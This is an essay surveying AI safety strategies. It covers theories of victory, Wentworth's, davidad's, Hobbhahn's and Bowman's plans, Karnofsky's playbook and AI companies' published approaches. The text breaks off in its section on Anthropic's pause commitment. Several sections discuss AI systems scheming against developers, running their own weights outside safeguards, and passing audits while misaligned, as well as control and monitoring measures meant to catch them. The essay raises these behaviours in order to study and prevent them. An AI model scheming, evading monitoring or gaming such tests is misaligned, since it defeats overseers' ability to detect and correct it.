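# Does the AI safety field need an explicit plan for success?

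## What counts as a plan, a theory of victory or a playbook

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Most people who work in it agree that the risk is serious, but they disagree about whether the field needs a plan, meaning a written description of success and how to reach it.

People have repeatedly complained that no such plan exists. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay presenting one candidate, complains that the usual suggestions amount to a little more regulation, a little less, or reacting as things come up. It argues that people who want to regulate or react still need to know what they are aiming for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar demand years earlier. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger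 wrote up, they praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, although they thought the approach was wrong, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. They were happy for a plan to branch at points of uncertainty.

People who doubt that the field needs an explicit plan think that nobody yet knows enough to write one, and that many modest improvements will do more good. The two sides disagree partly about whether each improvement reduces AI risk somewhat, or whether improvements achieve very little until a complete set is in place.

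Any plan has to deal with two problems. The alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what its developers intend. The deployment problem is how to stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI once some developers know how to build it safely. Solving the first does not solve the second. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a developer that has safe superintelligence and still faces disaster, because a rogue AI may already be loose, less careful rivals may hold too much power, or the developer's safety methods may be too slow for the race it is in.

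### The vocabulary

From here on, a "plan" means a stated goal, the steps that lead to it, the assumptions those steps rest on, and what to do if an assumption fails. A plan is end-to-end if carrying out all its steps would be enough to reach the goal. A laboratory can have a good plan for its next two years that is not end-to-end.

A victory condition is a state of the world in which the catastrophic risk from AI counts as dealt with. One demanding example is existential security, where existential risk from AI is negligible, either permanently or for long enough to plan the future with care. A theory of victory, a phrase that comes from warfare, combines a victory condition with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

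Holden Karnofsky uses "playbook" to mean a set of actions that each help somewhat, whether or not the others succeed. A portfolio approach spreads effort across several strategies, some of which may not help at all, because nobody knows which view of the problem is right.

Suppose a foundation pays engineers to build a device that reveals where AI chips are and what they are computing. In a plan to halt AI development by treaty, the device is the step that lets governments detect violations, and the money achieves little if there is never a treaty. In a playbook, the device has to be useful without the treaty, for example by making chip smuggling harder. In a portfolio, the foundation can fund the device alongside alignment research that would hardly matter if the treaty succeeded.

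### Convergence Analysis on endgames

In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis made the fullest argument for thinking in theories of victory. It argues that AI governance should aim for existential security, and it calls any state that meets this standard an endgame. A theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must be secure and leave humanity free to choose its future later, which rules out a stable dystopia. The strategy must be plausible, so persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once doesn't qualify. It must also specify actions for somebody to take, which excludes hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier.

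Convergence Analysis argues that an endgame is necessary, and that managing AI risk indefinitely at a low level is not enough, because a risk that is not negligible makes catastrophe all but certain, given enough time. If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero. This assumes that p stays constant. If the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, the total can stay small for ever, and people who favour a playbook hope for a steadily falling risk. Convergence Analysis also sets a milder threshold than the word "negligible" suggests, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. At 500 years, with a constant yearly risk, that is 0.2% a year, or roughly an 18% chance of catastrophe in a century.

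Its other reasons are practical. Working towards one good outcome is easier than avoiding many bad ones, just as a chess beginner does better to learn one sound arrangement of the pieces than to memorise every opening trap. People who each work on a separate threat can also undo each other's work, or aim for incompatible final outcomes without noticing.

A theory of victory should also be robust, meaning that it holds up across all plausible scenarios, whether progress is fast or slow and alignment is easy or hard. Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to look like a set of conditionals (in this scenario, pursue this endgame by that strategy). It says in a footnote that this could equally be called a portfolio of theories, which is a large concession. It also suggests that, as long as no theory is clearly best, people should prefer work that serves several of them, such as raising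 public awareness or strengthening governance organisations. In practice, this advice is close to the portfolio approach.

Convergence Analysis examines three candidates without choosing between them. The first is a moratorium, an international agreement that indefinitely bans AI development beyond some threshold. If it held, it would provide security and keep options open. But it would need unprecedented coordination and tight control of computing power, despite strong military and economic incentives to cheat.

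The second is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces the ban. This makes enforcement easier but creates other problems. A mistake in building the enforcer might be impossible to reverse, and nobody has settled who should build it or whose interests it should serve. Convergence Analysis suggests that the Leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed unaided. This rule compares the Leviathan's chance of failure with the moratorium's chance of success, when it should compare how likely each is to succeed and how bad each failure would be. For example, if the chance of bad goals is 30% and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20%, the rule rejects the Leviathan, even though it could work up to 70% of the time.

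Defensive acceleration, the third candidate, means developing protective uses of AI (in cybersecurity or biosecurity, for instance) before harmful ones, until defence has a lasting advantage. Private companies have little reason to prioritise their research this way, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. Convergence Analysis thinks the strategy may work better alongside another theory of victory than alone.

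One reader replied that the whole approach cannot work for AI, because theories of victory in war come from studying what failed in earlier wars, and AI has no earlier wars. The closest thing to a record in the essay is the history of nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its brief monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm. Albert Einstein rejected that course and argued for world government, while Niels Bohr tried to bring about an understanding with the Soviet Union. None of these theories of victory came true. Convergence Analysis says that the world has still not reached existential security from nuclear war, since deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally. Still, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The reader's objection is a good reason to hold any theory of victory for AI loosely, but a weaker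 reason for not having one, because a playbook has no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from either.

### How far the victory condition can move

People who agree that a plan should state its end state can have very different end states in mind. Carlsmith starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some humans have access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do. He counts any outcome without Safety as a failure, Safety without Benefits as a "costly non-failure" that he would accept if necessary, and both together as "victory".

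He then distinguishes three ways of not failing. Humanity avoids the alignment problem if it never builds superintelligent agents, though it might still get the benefits from narrower AI or enhanced human minds. It handles the problem if it builds such agents safely but cannot safely use their main abilities, perhaps because it can trust them only with mathematics or only in tight confinement. It solves the problem if it builds the agents, can safely use those abilities, and achieves both Safety and Benefits.

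Solving the problem in his sense does not require methods that would work for still more powerful systems or keep pace with reckless competitors. It also does not require AI that fully shares human values, or even that the world get through the next few decades without losing control. His benefits condition requires only that somebody could use superintelligence well, so a world in which a totalitarian regime uses it badly could still meet the definition. Convergence Analysis would reject that outcome because it closes off humanity's options.

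Carlsmith sets the bar there because he thinks the discussion has focused too much on solving the whole future in advance. He wants to put people a few years from now in a position to get safe, superintelligent help with the rest. His end state is therefore a handover point, while Convergence Analysis asks for centuries of security. He acknowledges that solving alignment in his sense is far from enough to prevent a later loss of control. An end-to-end plan that used his definition would need further steps after alignment was solved, and most of them would belong to the deployment problem.

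### Wentworth's "The Plan"

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has posted his plan at the end of each year since 2021. The first post, *The Plan* (2021), has four steps. The first two are to sort out the basic confusions about what an agent is, and to build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. The last two, an ellipsis and "profit", are a joke acknowledging that the detail stops there. Wentworth gave the plan better than even odds of working in time, and his median guess was that AI would reach human level in 10 to 15 years.

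He puts theory first because he thinks nobody understands alignment well enough to tell whether an experiment has brought success closer. Engineers could keep extending a glider's range, for example, without getting closer to the moon. Most of his work has been on "natural abstraction", the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same concepts because of the structure of the world. His usual example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty so quickly that soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything, even for a superintelligence. If the things people care about are also concepts that different minds would share, a researcher could find them inside a trained network and use them to steer it.

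Wentworth has changed the steps over the years. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he no longer took human values as the first target. He now treated the question of which target a network can naturally express (human values, willingness to accept correction, doing what the user means) as one for experiment. He was hopeful, and gave a 40% chance that the field would converge within a year or two on decoding the internal language of neural networks. *The Plan − 2023 Version* replaced the middle steps with making interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) reliable, looking through the AI's concepts for a good target, and redirecting the AI's own search process towards it. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared method, and his odds had fallen below even. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports one solid result to build on, a mathematical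 account of summaries that capture everything distant parts of a system have in common. Finding the next one is now the main work.

A commenter on the 2025 update doubts that the route can work, because concepts such as love or humour may depend on how human minds are built. If so, an AI built differently would have no natural version of them to find.

Wentworth leaves a good deal to others, partly on principle. In the comments on the 2022 update, he wrote that a real plan may count as its own steps only what the planner can do alone, and that everything else must be something other people will do anyway. He does not expect large AI companies to become wise, but he hopes good research will shift the fashions they follow. The rule is an excellent guard against wishful thinking, but it also excludes most of what the deployment problem seems to require, which is for governments and rival companies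 to do things they would not do by default.

In the 2023 version, he goes further and says he isn't really trying to make the plan happen. He imagines many possible routes and works on the "robust bottlenecks", the subproblems that block most of them. So the best-known document called "The Plan" describes a method that is partly a playbook. It does have one feature of a proper plan, which is a stated condition for changing course. If human-level AI looks 18 to 24 months away, the plan is to stop and build the best thing current understanding allows.

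### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple (davidad) tried to specify a complete plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he asked how to build an AI system that would help to end the "acute risk period", the years in which someone's dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe, without adding catastrophic risks of its own. His design resembles a pivotal act, a single decisive action, usually by the first holder of powerful aligned AI, that prevents others from building dangerous AI. In his version, a coalition of stakeholders would have to approve the action first. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) explains the design and collects objections to each part.

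It begins with a world model. AI systems somewhat short of human level would draft a formal simulation of the world, from quantum chemistry upwards, and people would check it line by line. Since nobody can be sure their theory is right, the model is a set of probability distributions, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst of them. The aim is to prove that P(harm | π) ≤ ε for every distribution P in the set C, where π is the AI's policy. davidad thought the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie point out that nobody had run a simulation of this kind at any scale, that much human knowledge is not in computable form, and that, by one specialist's count, three people in the world fully understood the mathematics.

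In the second stage, people specify what must not happen. AI assistants help them put their wishes into the model's formal language, then look for scenarios that obey every rule but would still appal them. The specification doesn't need to be a full theory of human values, much as a person can protect their hearing by keeping the volume under 80 decibels without understanding music. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad is optimistic about rules that ensure safety for a few weeks, but his own post considers letting the top-level system run for decades. The two think a partial specification is risky over that long a period. They also ask who would take part (countries, religions, future generations?) and how to weight their votes.

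To build the verified AI, the developers next train a policy inside the simulation. They then use a model checker, a program that tests a system against a formal specification, to try to prove that the policy respects the rules. Other AI systems may suggest shortcuts to the checker, but these can affect only how long the proof takes, not whether it is correct. In 2017 the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons, and by 2022 about a million. But for AI agents that learn by trial and error, checking worked only in simple environments when Kolly and Segerie wrote.

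At deployment, stakeholders vote on whether to release the policy. If released, it assigns small tasks to narrow agents. Every part of the system has a deadline after which its reward turns negative, so a well-trained agent shuts itself down. davidad describes this as a shutdown timer and acknowledges that it is not a shutdown button. The harder objection is that the method is slow and needs AI close to human level. Kolly and Segerie therefore expect that, before the vote, the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Finishing the system would then depend on addressing the same deployment problem it is meant to relieve.

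davidad claimed that if any of his assumptions failed, the failure would show before deployment and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For the proof itself this seems right, since without a proof there is no launch. The world model is another matter. A proof covers only the distributions in the set, and if reality lies outside it the checker will pass the policy all the same. Kolly and Segerie grant that the mathematics does not deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. A commenter on *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* wanted early prototypes precisely because he or she expected them to fail.

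The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million behind the idea through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which davidad led. In 2024 he marked his original post as largely outdated by the programme's thesis. One part of the programme, Technical Area 1, was to build the language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Another, Technical Area 2, was to do the machine learning. ARIA stopped the second phase of Technical Area 2 just before applications closed. In November 2025 it explained that, based on the trend over the last four or five frontier models, it expected many of the capabilities it had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025).

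Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. ARIA is expanding Technical Area 1 and turning its tools into open infrastructure, with cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first uses. It now backs eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, including the code on millions of Android devices, and it considers further applications each quarter. ARIA dropped a step because others had already supplied it, which a good plan should allow. But the goal has changed too. Provably secure phones would be worth having whatever happens with the rest of the architecture, so they belong in a playbook, but they are a long way from ending the acute risk period.

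### Questions to put to a plan

Four questions apply to any of these documents. What end state is it meant to reach, and how long must that state last? Who acts at each step, and would they do it anyway or need to be persuaded? What must be true for the steps to work, and could anyone find out that it is false before depending on it? Does the plan include a fallback if a step fails?

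## The arguments for one shared plan and for many separate efforts

Nobody can put these questions to a plan that doesn't exist, and people in the field disagree about whether to write one that everybody would share. The case for a shared plan has four premises:

1. If people carry on as they are, the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high.
2. Success takes several parts, such as safe AI and a way to make every developer build it safely, and all of them must be in place together.
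3. When people coordinate only informally, some of those parts get little or no work.
4. A written plan would show which parts are missing, and people and money would then move to them.

Hardly anyone in the debate thinks the present risk is acceptable. Even Karnofsky, who doesn't want a plan, scored humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. The disagreement is about the other three premises.

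Advocates of a central plan look for missing parts by asking whether AI would be safe if a given project succeeded completely. A method for controlling even a hostile superintelligence would not protect anyone from developers who didn't use it. To adopt a training method that solved alignment, a company might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and years on rebuilding, and someone would have to make it do so. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, they would still have to detect cheating and deal with third countries. In each case the missing part is the deployment problem, and advocates conclude that the field neglects it.

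Asking whether AI would be safe if a single project succeeded is too strict a test of that project. A vaccine laboratory is useful even though it doesn't vaccinate anyone. A better question is whether AI would be safe if every current project succeeded, because a "no" would mean that nobody is doing some of the necessary work.

Even so, a plan can identify a gap without getting anyone to fill it. *The bottleneck is political will not research* argues that good safety practices already exist but go unused, mainly because most AI policymakers don't believe there is a problem. If that is right, a plan would point to a gap that everyone in the field can already see, though it might still persuade some researchers to talk to politicians.

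A shared plan could also do harm. If the whole field follows a plan that rests on a mistake, nobody may be left working on the approach that would have succeeded. Defenders reply that a plan can reserve people and money for alternatives. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* also calls for backup approaches, and for plans that assume something will go wrong. Such a reserve helps only if someone who doubts the plan decides how to use it. Otherwise it will go to alternatives that the plan's supporters find sensible, and those may share the plan's mistake.

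Some people go further and say that having no plan is better than having any plan, because a wide search is more likely to find the unusual idea that works. Defenders of a shared plan answer that the field should then adopt the wide search as its plan, perhaps for two years, and afterwards concentrate on whatever has done best. This answer stretches "plan" to cover anything that people do on purpose. A search with no stated end state is a portfolio in the sense used here. Setting an end date for the search is still useful, because people then have to look at what they found.

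### Hobbhahn's plan for a company in a hurry

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) is an attempt at a plan for the hardest case. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, imagines that an AI company asks him for advice. The company is convinced it will build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027. It will carry out any plan he gives it that causes a delay of no more than three months. He thought timelines this short were plausible, and argued that anyone who gave them more than a 10% chance should want a plan for them.

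He deliberately assumes a gloomy scenario in which safety research produces no breakthroughs, governments make no major changes, and nobody is willing to stop racing. He then sets two minimum goals. One is that the company can protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise a thief, or the AI itself, could run the model elsewhere without safeguards. The other is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. A company that reached both goals could have its AI do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year and use the results to make the next system safe.

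Hobbhahn sorts his measures into two layers, and he called the top one absolutely required. In that layer, he says the company should keep the AI's written reasoning readable and honest, monitor it closely, and have controls that work even if the AI is hostile. It also needs good tests, strong security and a much better understanding of how scheming arises. The lower layer is important but less urgent, and includes better alignment training, basic research, a stronger safety culture and more openness about companies' plans.

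He admits that he doesn't specify how much risk the company should accept or how much it should spend on safety. He also admits that he adds safeguards without evidence that they fail for different reasons, so one trick might get past several of them. He acknowledges an inconsistency too, since a company that won't wait more than three months may refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. A commenter added that the plan stops at the first aligned AGI and doesn't cover what happens when others steal or copy it. The plan therefore isn't end-to-end, and it again leaves out the deployment problem.

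Another commenter, Akash, objected that by assuming governments won't react in time, Hobbhahn had left out all the work that might make them react. Akash wanted a companion plan in which people would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to senior officials, prepare for emergencies, and have proposals ready for when politicians become alarmed. American policy can change very quickly, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea and said writing his own post had been a good exercise in setting priorities.

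The assumption makes sense for a company, which can't count on a government to rescue it. It makes much less sense for the field as a whole, because people in the field can affect what governments do.

The most damaging objection was to the word "required". Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim meant that catastrophe would be very likely if a company kept its AI's reasoning readable and monitored it well but had no second line of defence. One commenter thought such a company would very probably stop its AI from scheming successfully, and that anyone pessimistic enough to disagree should expect the full plan to fail too. Hobbhahn conceded the point and weakened his claim, saying instead that leaving out one of these measures meant more risk than humanity should accept.

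This concession removes the strongest reason for calling the document a plan. If a company can leave out a measure and still have a fair chance, the top layer is a playbook with a high standard.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky avoids the word "plan" because he thinks it suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several unlikely things. That is true of starting a company, but it may not be true of avoiding an AI takeover, because humanity could get lucky. In his earlier writing, he gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. By 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, he thought things had a roughly even chance of going well, however recklessly people behaved.

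He expects a period in which AI systems are about as capable as people and can't yet take over. Some of them may have bad motives but could still do useful work, as plenty of people with bad motives do. A few months of labour from huge numbers of such systems could amount to millions of person-years. Developers could use it to work on alignment, produce evidence that convinces politicians of the danger, and build technology for enforcing agreements between rivals. He compares this with covid-19, where he thinks vaccines greatly reduced the danger even though most of the policy response made little sense or did harm.

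The playbook has four kinds of action: alignment research, standards and monitoring, building a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Karnofsky claims that a little success at any one of them helps a little, and that a lot of success at any one could put humanity in a very good position even if the others go badly.

Karnofsky's claim about small successes is easy to believe, but his claim about big ones is less convincing. His big success in alignment is a method that works on far more capable AI and costs so little that any company can afford it. This would be enough by itself only because it would also solve much of the deployment problem. His big success in standards ends with governments, probably led by the United States, enforcing them on other countries. He concedes that the claim about big successes hardly applies to information security. He also told 80,000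 Hours that he saw no way to make the risk from AI really low without government policy playing an important part. So the choice between a plan and a playbook may depend on the victory condition. Separate efforts can each reduce the risk, but by Karnofsky's account they can't reduce it to anything like existential security unless the work on government policy succeeds.

Karnofsky has a personal interest in one of the four, helping AI companies. His wife co-founded Anthropic and became its president. He disclosed this when he set out the playbook, and he joined the company in 2025. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky replied that people shouldn't trust him and should judge his arguments instead. In the playbook, he had already called helping AI companies the trickiest of the four and the one that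 could do the most harm.

By 2025 he could also list 39 projects that excited him. In 2016, he recalled, people who wanted to help could do little except theorise, build the community or spread the message. Now they could train deceptive AI models to study deception, stop anyone from planting secret loyalties in a new model, or train AI to do alignment research. People on such projects have a clear goal and can usually tell whether they have reached it. When it is hard to say which project matters most, he advises people to pick the one that suits them.

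This advice could easily produce the gaps that planners fear. People enjoy projects with clear goals and quick results, but getting rival governments to enforce a safety rule offers neither. Karnofsky thought that slightly too many people were working on US federal policy because the political climate was so unfriendly. But if enforcement is indispensable, an unfriendly climate is a reason to have more people work on it.

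### The argument from luck

Another argument for many separate efforts is that people can learn little from results. In poker, a strong professional's edge over a competent player is perhaps 5% of the money wagered, and it takes tens of thousands of hands to distinguish that edge from luck. Humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once. Expert forecasts of world events are close to guesswork a few years ahead, and what people can measure may mislead them. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's analysts tracked casualties and air sorties, and their figures improved while the United States was losing. According to this argument, if nobody can tell a good strategy from a lucky one, the field should act like a venture investor, who backs many strange ideas for years and expects the profits from a few to cover the losses on the rest.

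This argument is a good reason not to chase whatever seemed to work last month, and a warning against favoring a project mainly because its results are measurable. But it doesn't support the view that unpopular ideas are better than they look, because if nobody can judge ideas, nobody can judge the unpopular ones either. Ten-year commitments also don't suit people who expect AI to replace top researchers in two or three years. And while a venture fund can profit from one enormous success even if its other investments fail, an alignment method that is useless without enforcement depends on the enforcement effort succeeding too.

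### All the parts or any of them

The chance of success depends heavily on whether alignment, security and international enforcement are all needed or any one is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they have independent chances of 50%, 50% and 5%, and that the field can add 30 percentage points to one of them. If all three are needed, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1.25%. If any one is enough, only the failure of all three prevents success, so the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 76.25%.

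| | No extra effort | 30 points more for the 5% part | 30 points more for a 50% part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success takes all three | 1.25% | 8.75% | 2% |
| Any one is enough | 76.25% | 83.75% | 90.5% |

The field should therefore work on its weakest part if success requires every part, and build on what already works if one part is enough. The advice to work on the weakest part holds across a much wider range of costs. When success requires all three parts, a point added to enforcement is worth ten points added to alignment, so enforcement is the better choice even if progress there is several times as expensive. When any one part is enough, a point added to alignment is worth only 1.9 points added to enforcement, so enforcement is still the better choice if it is so neglected that the same money buys twice as much improvement there.

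Real efforts aren't independent, and Hobbhahn worried that his safeguards might fail together. If any one part is enough for success, the chance of success drops from 76.25% to 52.5% when alignment and security always succeed or fail together.

Karnofsky describes the same disagreement as one about how good work affects the odds of success. On what he calls the "logistic success curve", good work barely changes the odds until it passes a threshold, and then they rise sharply. He told 80,000 Hours that people who believe in this curve, including Yudkowsky, seem to expect AI to pursue some goal ruthlessly, so that anything except the right goal kills everyone. Karnofsky expects something messier, where AI systems could have many motives their makers dislike without wanting to take over the world, and partial fixes would be worth having. He said he had tried hard to understand the other view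 and had failed.

### The plan of 2024

Such arguments are hard to test, but the field can look back on one recent plan. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, describes the plan that its writer believed the AI safety community was following in mid-2024. The community would gain time, mainly through companies' voluntary commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Meanwhile, developers would build AI that could do useful research, using whatever alignment and control methods worked for the time being. People would then use the AI's work to develop technical and political solutions for superintelligence.

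That last step got the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise it. Advocates of a shared plan would expect a gap like this, although nobody could have done much of the work before AI was capable of useful research.

The second post of *Have we already lost?* describes how attempts to buy time went badly. Other companies made weaker commitments than Anthropic, and Anthropic later loosened its own. AI progress was fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 looked possible, and the new US administration openly opposed AI safety. The plan had assumed there would be enough political will for conditional pauses, but there wasn't. The more ambitious technical research had not produced major results either.

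The assumption that makeshift methods could get useful work out of fairly weak AI held up better. The third post of *Have we already lost?* reports that these methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. Models' written reasoning was still fairly honest, though the writer warns that this may be fragile. Anthropic's models were also among the best, although the company had less computing power than its rivals. This made the plan's second choice for buying time, winning the race by enough months to be able to slow down, more realistic. The writer concludes that we have not already lost.

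People hadn't agreed on what the commitments meant. According to the blog post that introduced them, quoted in *Have we already lost?*, companies should expect to halt development when they saw dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, told 80,000 Hours that he had never meant for a company to stop alone while its competitors went ahead. A shared plan might have exposed this misunderstanding. But the original materials contained a written escape clause for companies whose competitors went ahead, and people still misread them.

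None of this is strong evidence for or against planning. The writer wrote the plan down two years late, so the field had no shared document to criticise in 2024, and nobody can know how those years would have gone with one. A better document wouldn't have changed the result of an American election, but it could have described what to do if the companies didn't keep their commitments.

One reader of *Have we already lost?* replied that this had been "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and never the plan of the whole field. Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had spent much of its effort on making sure that other plans could go ahead. If the reader is right, the field was pursuing several plans, and one of the larger ones went badly. But that plan also called for investing heavily in Anthropic, and *Have we already lost?* estimates that by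 2026 the company employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Commenters objected that many safety organisations aren't part of Anthropic, and that the estimate is least accurate for governance work. If it is even roughly right, the field now depends heavily on one company, which is close to the single point of failure that critics of a shared plan warn about, even though the field never agreed on a shared plan.

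## What the leading AI companies have published as plans

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a good deal about safety, much of it in frameworks that set out which safeguards the company will add as its models become more capable. These frameworks are different from a plan for success. A company could follow its framework fully, reach a capability for which it has no safeguard, and stop. If a rival carried on, the world might be no safer. Hobbhahn and others have asked the companies for something more detailed.

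### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set a single goal, to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the remaining alignment problems. The company planned to train models first on human feedback, then to help people judge work they can't judge alone, and then to do alignment research. According to *OpenAI's alignment plans*, the company thought it could probably do this without fundamentally new ideas. It also thought that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could leave nearly all the thinking to AI and spend their time on review.

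Yudkowsky and Soares saw this as a form of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which Rob Bensinger wrote up, they said companies could stay vague to protect secrets, but they wanted something more concrete than building AGI and trusting its makers to be conscientious. In the comments, someone replying from OpenAI's side welcomed the post and asked for more critiques.

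Several critics worried about timing. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 warning from Jan Leike, who co-wrote the plan, that by the time an AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating the work that makes AI more powerful. His reason was that most daily alignment work resembles ordinary machine-learning research. In that case, OpenAI would have to assign its automated researchers to safety while its rivals used theirs to move faster, and the plan had no step for that.

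In July 2023 OpenAI added a four-year deadline for solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, check it, stress-test the whole process, and then use huge amounts of computing power to align stronger systems.

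Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The four years run until July 2027, so the episode is little evidence of whether the technical idea works. The plan broke down because it depended on the company to keep supplying people and computing power, with no fallback if it stopped.

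OpenAI's 2025 statements are less specific about the end state. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, describes safety as something the company learns by releasing models gradually, with several layers of safeguards and with people in control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company still aims to build an automated researcher, now for AI research in general. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI wanted to have one by March 2028, but he gave no date for solving alignment.

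### Anthropic's portfolio and checklist

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic planned for three scenarios instead of assuming it knew how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are nearly enough, and the company should worry more about misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, avoiding catastrophe is possible but takes a great deal of scientific work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world can stop building it. The plan therefore has a real fallback, but Anthropic acknowledged that signs of the pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so it might not know when to switch.

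In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone.

The most complete description of success from inside Anthropic is *The Checklist* (2024) by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group there. He published it as his own best guess, warning that it didn't commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He assumed that AI able to replace people in any remote job would probably arrive this decade, if it was possible at all, and could lead to much more powerful systems within months or years.

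His first chapter covers preparation. Anthropic has to stay as close to the frontier as its safety rules allow, because he thinks it can do little useful safety work otherwise. It also has to align early human-level systems fairly well and build safeguards that would hold even if those systems tried to cause harm. It should prepare its finances so that the company could survive a pause of unknown length, even at a loss. And it needs respected outside organisations to judge its safety arguments, but it can't create those organisations by itself without a conflict of interest.

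In the second chapter, human-level AI does most of the remaining research. By the end of this chapter, Anthropic must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment or done something nearly as difficult, such as making AI reliably accept correction. It must also be able to protect its models from the most capable governments. The third chapter, when AI is broadly superhuman, has no tasks. Bowman hopes that by then institutions with democratic legitimacy will be making the important decisions.

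Bowman's end state is a handover, much like Carlsmith's. Bowman is unusually frank about what has to go right, but the hardest item on the list, perfect alignment, depends on work that AI systems will do later. Bowman also doesn't say how to restrain a rival that skips the list.

### Bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman's 2025 proposal, describes how developers could get through the second chapter without a deep understanding of alignment. They would train a model by existing methods and audit it in many ways at once, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and look for the cause again if they saw serious warning signs. Bowman thinks half a dozen good tests would together catch any dangerous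 misalignment in a system of about human ability, although no single test would be reliable.

He acknowledges that repeated testing can select for models that are good at passing. How much to trust a pass also depends on how common misaligned models are to begin with. Suppose a fraction a of training attempts produces an aligned model, which always passes, and a fraction e of misaligned models slips through. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

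(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

If half of all attempts to align a model succeed and 1% of misaligned models pass the tests, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, about 50% are. Developers would have some warning of the second case, because they would need about fifty attempts on average to get a pass, compared with about two in the first. These figures hold only if the tests don't get weaker with use, and Bowman expects that they will.

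Under the proposal, if attempts keep failing in consistent ways, developers should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. Bowman expects the method's main assumptions to start failing once AI is substantially superhuman at reasoning. If each new attempt turns out to be slow and expensive, the method also works only when competitors and regulators leave developers enough time, and the proposal has no way to secure that time.

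### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic hoped that this commitment would force it to develop safeguards quickly, that competitors would copy the policy, and that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act.

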